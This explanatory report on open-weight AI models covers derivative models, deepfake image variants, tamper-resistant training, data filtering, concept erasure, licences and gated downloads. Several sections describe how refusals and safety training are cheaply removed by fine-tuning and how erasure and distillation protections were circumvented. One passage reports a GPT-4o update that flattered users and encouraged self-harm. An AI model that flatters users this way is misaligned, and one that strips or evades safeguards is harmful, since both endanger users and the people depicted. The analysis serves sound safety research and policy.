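Weights are numbers, so a user can also combine models by arithmetic. Suppose two people have fine-tuned the same base model, one for medicine and one for Vietnamese. If Δ*W*₁ and Δ*W*₂ are the changes they made to a matrix, a simple merged model uses

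*W* = *W*₀ + λ₁Δ*W*₁ + λ₂Δ*W*₂

If a weight was 0.50 in the base model, 0.54 in the medical version and 0.47 in the Vietnamese one, then with both λs set to 1 the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.51. Merging requires no training data and can run on an ordinary computer. The merged model sometimes has both abilities, but sometimes the changes interfere and it does neither job well, so the user has to test it.

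Many people also quantise models, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 27 billion weights takes 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 13.5 gigabytes at four bits, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Quantising to four bits usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

*Darwin Family* (2026) reports that by 22 April 2026 people had downloaded the official files for its merged language models about 33,000 times and copies uploaded by others, many of them quantised, about 64,000 times. About two-thirds of the downloads therefore came from copies that would remain if the developers deleted their own files. The paper's comparison of these numbers to the popularity of reasoning models from major labs seems generous, since Alibaba's Qwen models had about 154 million downloads in February 2026 alone.

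### How many derivative models there are

The number of models on Hugging Face has grown quickly. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports over 300,000 in August 2023, and *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found 555,755 on 18 March 2024. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports 1.86 million by mid-2025.

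Not all of these models are generative, and most have no recorded parent. Laufer and colleagues found that uploaders had recorded 191,072 models, about one in ten, as fine-tuned from another model on the site. The true number must be higher, because uploaders don't have to record this. Their counts also imply that about a fifth of the 191,072 came from a model that was itself fine-tuned. Some chains of derivatives, including merged models, were nearly 40 generations long. The model with the most direct descendants was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

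A language model from IBM's Granite 3.1 series, for example, had 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, but through those two the family grew to 147 models over five generations. IBM would have had to follow every branch to know what people had made from its model.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the task listed for each derivative with the task listed for its parent, and the two differed in 23% of cases. This is probably the closest thing to a measurement of repurposing, but it is rough. Uploaders choose the labels, and some changes may only correct a mistake. The comparison also misses a chatbot modified to stop refusing requests, because it is still labelled "text generation".

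Derivatives tend to support fewer languages than their parents and to come with less documentation. On average, a derivative's descriptive page was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had a page labeled as automatically generated. Someone using a model several generations down may therefore have trouble finding out what earlier developers changed.

Newer figures cover only language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight models, which had been downloaded 2.04 billion times by March 2026, up from 339 million a year earlier. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were based on Qwen models, up from 1% in January 2024. The share based on Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had since fallen to 11%. One company's decisions about a few base models can therefore affect most new derivatives.

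Download counts don't measure use very well. Automated software may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company that serves a million customers may download it once. In Lambert and Brand's figures, about three-quarters of downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion weights. These models run on modest hardware, but automated tests also use them a lot, so the figures may exaggerate their popularity with people.

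*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) shows that people use modified models as well as upload them. Fine-tuned models received 21% of Hugging Face downloads, models with further pretraining 16%, and quantised models 4%, for a total of about two in five.

### Image models made to depict real people

Most derivatives are harmless, but some people use the same freedom to make models of others without their consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted image-model variants built to generate pictures of identifiable people. They worked from the names, tags and descriptions on two model-sharing sites and, for ethical reasons, generated no pictures.

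Researchers collected every model variant on one site that its uploader had tagged as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439, which had 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 each. Uploads were still rising in December 2024, when people added almost 2,400 variants. Nearly half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one variant, but one user had contributed 975.

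Of the 100 most downloaded variants, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. Actors and musicians made up 71 of the 100. Further down the list, variants tagged "celebrity" did not always depict famous people. More than 1,000 variants carried a tag for Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

For the second part, Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 variants of two popular model families by hand, excluding those with few downloads. They judged that 2,083 depicted real people, and 96% of these depicted women. Variants depicting real people made up 7% of those labelled in the older family and 29% in the newer one. They found no mention of consent in the descriptions they examined on the second site, which hosted fewer than 200 of the 2,083.

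The study can't show how many of these variants people used for sexual images. About 14.5% of the celebrity variants had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had an explicit one. But the site prohibits sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid explicit tags. The count also depends on honest tagging, and some variants may appear on both sites.

The totals leave out anything people kept to themselves or shared privately, which probably includes the worst material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues would not expect to find such models on public sites.

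A hosted image service could refuse many of these requests, but someone who has downloaded one of these variants can make any number of pictures without anyone else knowing.

### What a host loses when others copy the weights

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the ways a developer can intervene while hosting a model. The developer cannot use any of them on a downloaded copy.

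| Lever | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can log requests and investigate abuse | Only the person running the copy can log requests |
| Rate limits | The provider caps the number of requests | Hardware is the only cap |
| Revoking access | The provider can block an account | The copy keeps working |
| Updates | Every customer can get a fix at once | Each user decides whether to install it |
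| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | The copy and any further copies remain |

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively and, in some cases, encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If it had found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, it could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone use it.

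Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after its developer, Runway, tried to withdraw it. Runway published the model on Hugging Face in October 2022 and deleted its page there in August 2024, but other users already had the files and uploaded them again. Around the start of 2025, Hawkins and colleagues found that the model still had over three million downloads a month on the site.

The model's popularity probably helped it survive. Thousands of adapters work only with this model, so their users had a reason to keep it available. A developer may have a better chance of withdrawing an obscure model in its first few days, but nobody can check that every copy is gone.

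Users may abandon an old model for a better one, as the fall in Llama's share of new derivatives suggests. This limits the harm an outdated model can do, but it happens slowly and the developer doesn't control the timing. People who want a model for abuse may also be content with an old one, since images from an older generator can still hurt the people they depict.

Safety tests also lose some of their value. A developer tests one version before release, but Toh and Jain point out that the results don't carry over to models derived from it. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues say that people have shared thousands of language models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Researchers have had mixed success so far in making released weights resist such changes.

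Hosting sites can still remove a modified model, and application makers can check what their users generate. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, divides responsibility among developers, people who modify models, hosting sites and application makers. But Partnership on AI also warns that some responsibilities can go unmet when so many organisations share them.

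### Research, privacy and existing tools

The permanence of downloaded weights also lets honest users keep a model after its provider retires it. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, but they accept that open weights help with private use, neglected languages, reproducible research and independent audits.

Open weights benefit research. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study safety on a model close to the frontier. Much of what outsiders know about access restrictions, including most of the results on proxy-tuning, also comes from open-weight models.

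Public sharing can make abuse easier to study. Hawkins and colleagues could count variants and downloads because the two sites publish them, but outsiders can't count the harmful requests that a hosted image service receives. Anyone comparing open-weight models with hosted services from the outside will therefore see more abuse of the open-weight models, partly because more of it is visible, although neither researchers nor developers can see private copies.

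The evidence for economic benefits is weaker. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites estimates that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but it acknowledges that studies of advanced open-weight models are scarce. Other open technologies may be a poor guide to the value of a downloadable model, especially when a cheap hosted one would do the same job.

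Supporters of open weights also argue that only marginal risk should count, as NTIA did in its analysis. In 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary.

Sexual fakes are a good test of this argument because people were making them with photo-editing software long before image generators existed. But each convincing edit takes skill and time, whereas a downloaded variant can produce as many fakes as its user wants. Uploads of variants depicting real people jumped in August 2024, the month a better open-weight image model came out. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the new model caused the jump, but they can't prove it from the timing alone. They also have no count of fakes made by other means, so the size of the additional harm is unknown, though it is unlikely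 to be close to zero.

The argument is stronger for a model that is no better than those already available. But when many developers make this comparison in turn, each can say that its model is only slightly more capable than the last release. After ten such releases, the public has a model that none of them would have published in a single step.

Uncertainty about future harm also affects the choice between publishing and withholding weights. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far doesn't show that open-weight models are safe, and that waiting for clear evidence could be harmful because these models have "no undo button". A developer that is too cautious can publish the weights later, but people lose the research and products they would have built in the meantime. Casper and colleagues suggest studying staged releases, in which the developer offers partial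 access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. Hosting a model first won't reveal everything people will do with the weights, since the users most likely to cause harm have a reason to wait for the download.

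## Releasing weights that are harder to modify

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still try to make some later uses harder. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the finished model to resist changes, or publish only a compressed version that is awkward to train further. The protection has to be in the weights because users can switch off any filter that comes with them.

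### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold information it could otherwise provide, and further training can undo this. If the model never learned the information, removing its refusals won't reveal it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested how well this lack of knowledge persists under further training.

They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed text on biology that is relevant to weapons. The filter had two stages:

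1. Software searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on such topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated whether the content was hazardous. This rescued harmless texts that happened to use words such as "pathogen".

The strong version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part. The weak version used the classifier in the final part only, where it removed 4.96%. Nearly half of the documents the blocklist caught there were therefore classified as harmless.

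Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training did. But a developer can't apply the filter to a model it has already trained, and may not discover a mistake in the filter until the end of a long training run.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about hazardous biology, they did no better than guessing when they had to answer without a list of options. O'Brien and colleagues then trained all the models further on hazardous biology. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. (Each step updates the weights once, here using 16 passages of text.) Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

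One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal values when they resemble those associated with a forbidden topic. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose could therefore remove this safeguard by accident. The same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

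Among ordinary users, filtering mainly harms those who work in the filtered field. A virology student would probably get less help from a filtered model, but someone who wants a poem or a spreadsheet formula shouldn't notice the difference.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a filtered model could use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of scientific papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. Filtered models answered well, but models that also had circuit breaking resisted using the abstracts. No safeguard they tested worked against further training combined with supplied documents.

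This matters because many models can now search the web. The original paper played down the problem in a footnote, arguing that a person with a search tool could read the documents without the model's help. O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind, and in a post from autumn 2026 he worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He writes that he knows how to code but still gets much more done by having models run his experiments. By the same reasoning, a model could help someone who already has the right documents but lacks the time or skill to act on them.

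He now thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. A robust safeguard would also have to stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject when someone supplies the facts, and nobody yet knows how to build a safeguard that does this and lasts.

Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove most of those documents. A model does not need particular facts to be rude or willing to help with a harmful request.

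### Filtering in released language models

The experiment was limited to small models with no training in following instructions, and to multiple-choice questions on one subject. Results from larger models have been less encouraging.

OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight language model, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. After both models were trained to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability, so the reduction had no substantial effect. Halving a dataset still leaves the model many chances to learn each fact, which may explain why the result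 differs from that of *Deep Ignorance*, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking skills of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyber-related material from its training text and practice tasks. Moonshot announced the model in October 2026 and plans to publish the weights by 4 November. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. Nobody outside the company has verified these results.

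The filter doubled the model's shortfall from a perfect score, but the model still did better than its predecessor. The effect was much smaller than in the biology experiment, where the model had almost no relevant knowledge. Hacking may be harder to filter out because securing software takes many of the same skills as attacking it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. If it can't, a stronger filter would also make the model less useful to people who maintain software.

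### Filtering explicit pictures

Developers of image models have been filtering training data for longer. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI excluded every training picture that a classifier gave more than a 10% probability of containing sexual content. This also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. For version 2.1, released the following month, Stability AI continued training with the cut-off raised to 98%.

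A filter like this makes a child's request for a picture of a beach less likely to produce nudity, but it is probably much easier to undo with deliberate fine-tuning than the biology filter is. A model trained on athletes, paintings and swimwear has already learned most of what a body looks like, and DreamBooth needed only three to five photographs to teach a model to depict a particular dog. Explicit pictures are also much easier to find than expert text on pathogens.

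### Training the weights to resist change

If a model has already learned something dangerous, its developer can try to make the knowledge hard to bring back. Tamper-resistant training often does this by simulating attacks. In outline, it looks for weights θ that minimise

*L*_useful(θ) − λ *L*_harmful(*A*(θ))

*L*_useful is the model's error on ordinary tasks. *A*(θ) is the weights after a simulated attacker has trained the model further, and *L*_harmful is the error of that altered model on the forbidden task. The constant λ sets how much performance on ordinary tasks the developer is willing to give up for more protection.

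Suppose two versions of a model are equally useful. One has a harmful-task error of 5 as released and 1 after the simulated attack, while the other has an error of 4 as released and 3 after the attack. This training favors the second version, but the first would score better on an ordinary safety test, which measures only the model as released.

The calculation takes a lot of computing power because the developer has to simulate further training repeatedly. The method also protects only against the kinds of change that *A* represents. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have trained models against a narrow range of attacks, while someone with the weights can choose any attack.

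Casper and colleagues' review reports that ordinary safety training and methods for removing knowledge fail within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers test these methods, the best last for several hundred steps.

Part of that gap may come from counting examples in one case and training steps in the other. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, so a developer's claim of resistance to "thousands of examples" and a tester's finding of "several hundred steps" may describe the same result. A claim of resistance to tens of thousands of examples is harder to reconcile with the outside tests.

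The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more pessimistic. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that people can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said it is hard to overstate how limited progress has been, though he expects improvements. The estimates of how much training it takes to undo these methods differ by a factor of ten or more, but even the highest describes a short training job.

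Methods that resist modification for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and its ability to write fluently. Earlier tests had found both kinds of damage with TAR, one of the best-known of these methods. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison for that reason, and because training it was expensive and easily went wrong.

Some researchers have proposed teaching a model false information about dangerous procedures instead of trying to remove the true information. Casper and colleagues note that the false information often fails to carry over to related questions or changes answers that should have stayed the same. An ordinary user could therefore get a confident wrong answer to an innocent question, which is worse than a refusal because she may not notice the error.

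### Erasure and immunisation in image models

Concept erasure tries to make an image model forget something specific, such as nudity or a living artist's style. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, by Gandikota and colleagues (2023), does this by turning classifier-free guidance around. Guidance exaggerates the difference that a prompt makes to the predicted noise. Erasure trains the model to reverse this difference whenever the prompt contains the unwanted concept *c*:

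ε_new(*x*, *c*) = ε(*x*) − η [ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*)]

Here ε(*x*) is the original model's noise prediction without a prompt, ε(*x*, *c*) is its prediction with the concept as the prompt, and η sets the strength. If the two predictions for one number in the array are 1.0 and 1.3, and η is 1, the model learns to predict 0.7. After this training, the prompt pushes the picture away from the concept. The method needs no new photographs because the original model supplies both predictions.

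The same training can change related concepts. A model that has forgotten one painter may draw that painter's contemporaries differently, for example.

Concept erasure also left models able to draw what it was meant to remove. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham and colleagues (2023) recovered supposedly erased concepts from models edited with each of the methods they examined. The models had only stopped responding to the usual words for those concepts.

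Immunisation is the image-model counterpart of tamper-resistant training. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) simulates a user adapting the model to an unwanted concept, then changes the weights so that the adaptation produces poor images. In Zheng and Yeh's own tests, this made Stable Diffusion harder to adapt with LoRA, DreamBooth and Textual Inversion. They had planned for those methods, and the tests don't show how well the model would resist a determined user who tried another.

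A developer also has to decide in advance what to immunise against. It could collect pictures of a hundred film stars, but it can't do this for every private person whose photographs a stranger might use. Making the model resist learning any new face would protect more people, but it would also stop a user from making pictures of herself.

### Publishing only a distilled version

Some image developers publish a version of their own model that they have distilled, or compressed to work in a few sampling steps. They usually do this for speed, but it also makes the model harder to fine-tune.

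The reason is the training loss. Suppose a noisy array could equally well become either of two pictures, one with a black pixel (0) at a certain spot and one with a white pixel (1). An ordinary diffusion model minimises squared error, so its best prediction for that pixel is the average, a grey 0.5. This does no harm if many steps remain, because the array gradually settles on one picture and later predictions move to black or white.

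A model that generates pictures in one to four steps must produce a definite picture almost immediately. Developers therefore train the compressed model with a different loss, often one based on a second network that scores how real the pictures look, as in a GAN. If a user then fine-tunes the model with the ordinary squared error, she trains it to predict an average of the possible pictures again. The model may learn the new subject, but its pictures become blurry or distorted unless she uses more steps.

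The FLUX.1 family shows that it matters how a developer distils a model. Black Forest Labs released the family in August 2024 but kept the weights of the strongest version, pro, private. It published the weights of two models distilled from pro. One, schnell, makes a picture in one to four steps. The other, dev, takes many steps but reproduces the effect of classifier-free guidance with one run of the network per step instead of two.

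The second kind of distillation has hardly stopped users from modifying models. FLUX.1-dev had more direct descendants than any other model in the count by Laufer and colleagues. Schnell was harder to fine-tune, but a developer known as Ostris published OpenFLUX.1, a version trained to remove the distillation. Users could fine-tune it in the normal way, though it needed many more steps to generate each picture.

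Z-Image followed a similar course. In November 2025, Alibaba published Z-Image-Turbo, which has six billion weights and generates an image in eight steps, but held back the undistilled model. Ostris soon released an adapter that let people fine-tune Turbo without losing its speed, as long as the training was short. Short training was enough to teach the model a new style or character, but longer training still damaged the pictures. Alibaba published the undistilled model in January 2026, so users no longer needed the adapter.

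In both families, releasing only distilled models made fine-tuning slower and somewhat worse for a time, but a single volunteer removed much of the difficulty for everyone. Distillation makes generation faster for ordinary users, though few-step models often produce less varied pictures. As a safeguard, distillation hinders an illustrator who wants to teach the model her own style as much as someone who wants to make fakes.

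### Testing the worst case before release

Safety tests of a released model don't apply to modified copies, so OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 and tried to find out how dangerous a modified version could be. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

They made two kinds of modified model. For the first, they only removed the refusals, which brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero and left general ability intact. For the second, they also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They never released either kind.

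They compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals they had also removed. The table gives the results for biology.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that textbooks leave out | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
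| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Better than all three tested |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |

The modified model also did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

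Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so they compared a modified gpt-oss with unmodified rivals. This probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to those rivals, which strengthens OpenAI's case that it added little risk. A bigger weakness is that the test covers only one moment. People can later combine the same weights with better search tools, better training data and methods that nobody had in 2025. OpenAI can rerun the test with these, but it can't withdraw the model in response to the result.

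OpenAI also set the threshold and made the final decision. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise the lack of outside oversight and of a common standard. They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported testing hostile fine-tuning before release. Yet AISI considers audits with full access to the weights, along with filtering the training data, among the most important measures available.

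Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most powerful American open-weight model, on 15 October 2026. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and said it met the company's release criteria. Such training has failed quickly in the past, so that assurance is much stronger if Meta also tested modified copies. Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without filtering usefully shows the filter's effect on the released model, but not how much of the missing ability further training could restore.

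### How long resistance has to last

The 10,000 steps in that test used 300 million tokens, only about one part in 1,800 of the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack costs perhaps tens of dollars.

Suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle. The biology documents and main test that O'Brien and colleagues used are fairly harmless, but they belong to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to create. The biology part cost less, since the collection also covers other subjects. Someone who wanted truly dangerous material would need experts and might also need tens of thousands of dollars, which would stop many individuals but not a government. Most of this cost is paid only once, because the same data can train the next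 model, and other people can avoid it if someone uploads the modified weights.

The useful life of a safeguard also depends on what other developers publish. Suppose a company releases a protected model in January, and a rival releases an equally capable one without protection in March. If people can undo the first model's protection in a day, it delays misuse by a day. Even if the protection would take two years to undo, it delays misuse by only two months.

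A rival model may appear soon. In July 2026, AISI reported that on hacking tasks, leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). That lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. The gaps between open-weight developers are smaller still, and Casper describes a new model taking the lead among them every few weeks.

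A safeguard that lasts for minutes or hours therefore has almost no effect on skilled users, though it may deter casual ones until someone shares a modified copy. One that lasts for several months could matter for the most capable open-weight model, particularly if software companies use the time to fix the flaws the model can find. A greater benefit would require the developers of all comparable open-weight models to use safeguards that last.

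Even if every new model had a permanent safeguard against making sexual pictures of real people, most of the problem would remain, because older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 are still in circulation.

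## Licences, gated downloads and legal duties

Licences and laws penalise harmful uses of a model but, unlike safeguards trained into its weights, do not make those uses harder. They work only if someone notices the breach, can identify the person responsible and is willing to act.

### What a behavioural-use licence contains

An ordinary open-source licence lets people use software for any purpose. A behavioural-use licence also lets them download, change and share a model, but adds a list of things they must not do with it. Many of these licences go by the name RAIL, short for Responsible AI License. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 under one of them, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, which has these main clauses:

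| Clause | What it provides | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Anyone may use, change, share and sell the model without paying | None for the user |
| Use restrictions | Nobody may use it to break the law, harm minors, harass people, spread harmful falsehoods or give medical advice, among other things | A breach often depends on the user's purpose, which the developer can't see |
| Derivatives | The terms also cover modified versions and models trained on its outputs to perform similarly | The developer has to prove where a model came from |
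| Passing on | Anyone who shares the model or a derivative must impose the same use restrictions on the next user | People can leave the licence out when they upload a copy |
| Outputs | The developer claims no rights in the pictures, and users answer for what they make | Pictures carry no record of who made them |
| Enforcement | The developer may restrict use that breaks the terms, remotely or otherwise | It has no switch on a downloaded copy |

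An illustrator who trains an adapter for Stable Diffusion and shares it can choose most of her own terms and charge for the adapter, but she must prohibit every use that Stable Diffusion's licence prohibits. Anyone who merges her adapter into another model and shares the result must do the same. The restrictions are meant to carry over to every later model, but in practice this depends on every uploader passing them on.

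Normally only the developer can enforce a model's licence. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake made with the model is not a party to the licence, so she has to rely on other laws or persuade the developer to sue.

A developer may have a weak case against someone who breaks its licence. It could sue for copyright infringement, but copyright generally protects human authorship, and software sets a model's weights automatically during training. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2024 that copyright probably protects neither weights nor most outputs. If they are right, the developer could still sue for breach of contract, but only against people who accepted the terms, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have seen them.

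### How many models carry such a licence

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, looked up the licences of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had one, and more than a million had no stated terms. They report that 12.1% of models had behavioural-use licences and 61.5% had open-source ones. These percentages must refer only to the models with a licence, since 73.6% of all 1.7 million would be far more than 650,000. About 79,000 models would then have had behavioural restrictions.

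McDuff and colleagues describe the adoption of restrictions as growing. The number of restricted models has probably grown, but their share may have fallen from the level found in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which it rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. The two studies may have counted differently.

McDuff and colleagues also run a website that generates licences. Each licence includes ten compulsory restrictions, and users can add up to 15 more. People made 308 licences in about 14 months, half of them with added restrictions. Users most often chose clauses against deception, lawbreaking and malware, and least often chose those about death or bodily harm. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to imagine a text generator injuring anyone.

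Similar clauses can differ in scope. The BigScience licence, written for the language model BLOOM, forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which could cover political satire. Meta's Llama policy prohibits harassment, abuse, threats and bullying, and most satire involves none of these. A company that builds a product from several models has to comply with the use restrictions of all of them.

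Developers also change their licence terms between releases. Stable Diffusion started with behavioural restrictions, moved to an open-source licence and then went back to restrictions. DeepSeek released V3 with a list of forbidden uses, but released R1, which is built on V3, under the MIT licence, which has none. Someone who wants to avoid V3's restrictions can therefore use R1. Adding restrictions later doesn't help much either, because a developer can't normally withdraw the permission that came with copies people already have.

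McDuff and colleagues found almost no tools for detecting breaches of these clauses, which no court had tested at the time. Software can scan a company's code for licensed models, but it doesn't show how the company uses them. Watermarks and fingerprints could help trace a model or its outputs. Someone would still have to judge whether an output breaks a clause, and a university group that shares a model on Hugging Face is unlikely to have a legal department.

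### Terms on training with a model's outputs

Some licences also restrict distillation. Meta's have changed with each generation of Llama, and the terms of hosted services are stricter:

| Terms | Training another model on the outputs |
|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023) | Non-commercial research only |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) and Llama 3 (April 2024) | Not allowed for improving any other large language model, except versions of Llama itself |
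| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) to Llama 4 (April 2025) | Allowed, but if the developer distributes the new model, its name must begin with "Llama" |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Allowed |
| OpenAI's services | Not allowed for developing models that compete with OpenAI's |
| Anthropic's services | Not allowed for training competing models |

The Llama 3.1 licence gives up control of how people use outputs in exchange for advertising, by requiring that the names of models built with Llama start with "Llama". Compliance is unusually easy to check because only the name matters. DeepSeek still called one of its models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Meta does not seem to have objected in public. If a company lets a prominent breach of its simplest condition pass, others have little reason to expect it to enforce the harder ones.

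OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on their terms because they sell outputs and keep the weights private. They can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules, which is quicker than suing. But they have no contract with people who get the outputs from someone else. Anyone who downloads a public dataset of images generated by GPT-4o can train a model on it without having agreed to OpenAI's terms.

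The word "compete" is also ambiguous. A hospital that trains a small model to sort its own letters probably isn't competing with OpenAI, but the answer is less clear if it sells the model to other hospitals. Customers who want to follow the terms are likely to avoid unclear cases, so the terms may prevent some uses that the provider would have accepted.

### Applying for a download

A gated download adds a check before anyone gets the weights. On Hugging Face, for example, users log in, give their name and email address, and accept the terms. The developer can approve requests automatically or read each one. Approved users get the same file that an open download would provide, so the gate controls only who gets it first.

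Meta tried a strict form of gated download with the first LLaMA. It announced the model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the weights continued to circulate.

Approving more users for a gated download makes a leak of the weights more likely. If each approved user has an independent one in a thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 users and over 99% with 5,000.

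Even after the leak, the licence influenced people who wanted to stay within the law. The academic group that fine-tuned LLaMA into the chatbot Vicuna at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users had to get LLaMA's weights separately and add the differences to them. The RedPajama project set out to rebuild LLaMA's training data from public sources so that companies could have a similar model without Meta's conditions. The gate and licence slowed businesses and careful researchers, while hobbyists ran the leaked model at home.

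Meta allowed commercial use from Llama 2 onwards. It kept an application form but let users redistribute the weights under the same licence, so an approved user could legally upload a copy that others could download without applying. With the form, Meta knows who downloaded the model directly and can require them to accept the terms, which might help in a lawsuit, but people can still get the weights from another copy.

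### What hosting sites remove

A hosting site can delete a model even when the model's developer or the law can't easily reach it. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content that harasses people or shows them without their consent. Civitai, a site mainly for image models, hosted most of the deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted. It prohibited sexual images of real people, but until 2025 it let users share models that could generate other images of them.

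In May 2025, Civitai banned all models and pictures of real people, citing new laws and demands from its payment processors. The broader rule is much easier to apply because a moderator has to recognise a real person but no longer has to guess whether someone will use an innocently labelled model to make sexual fakes.

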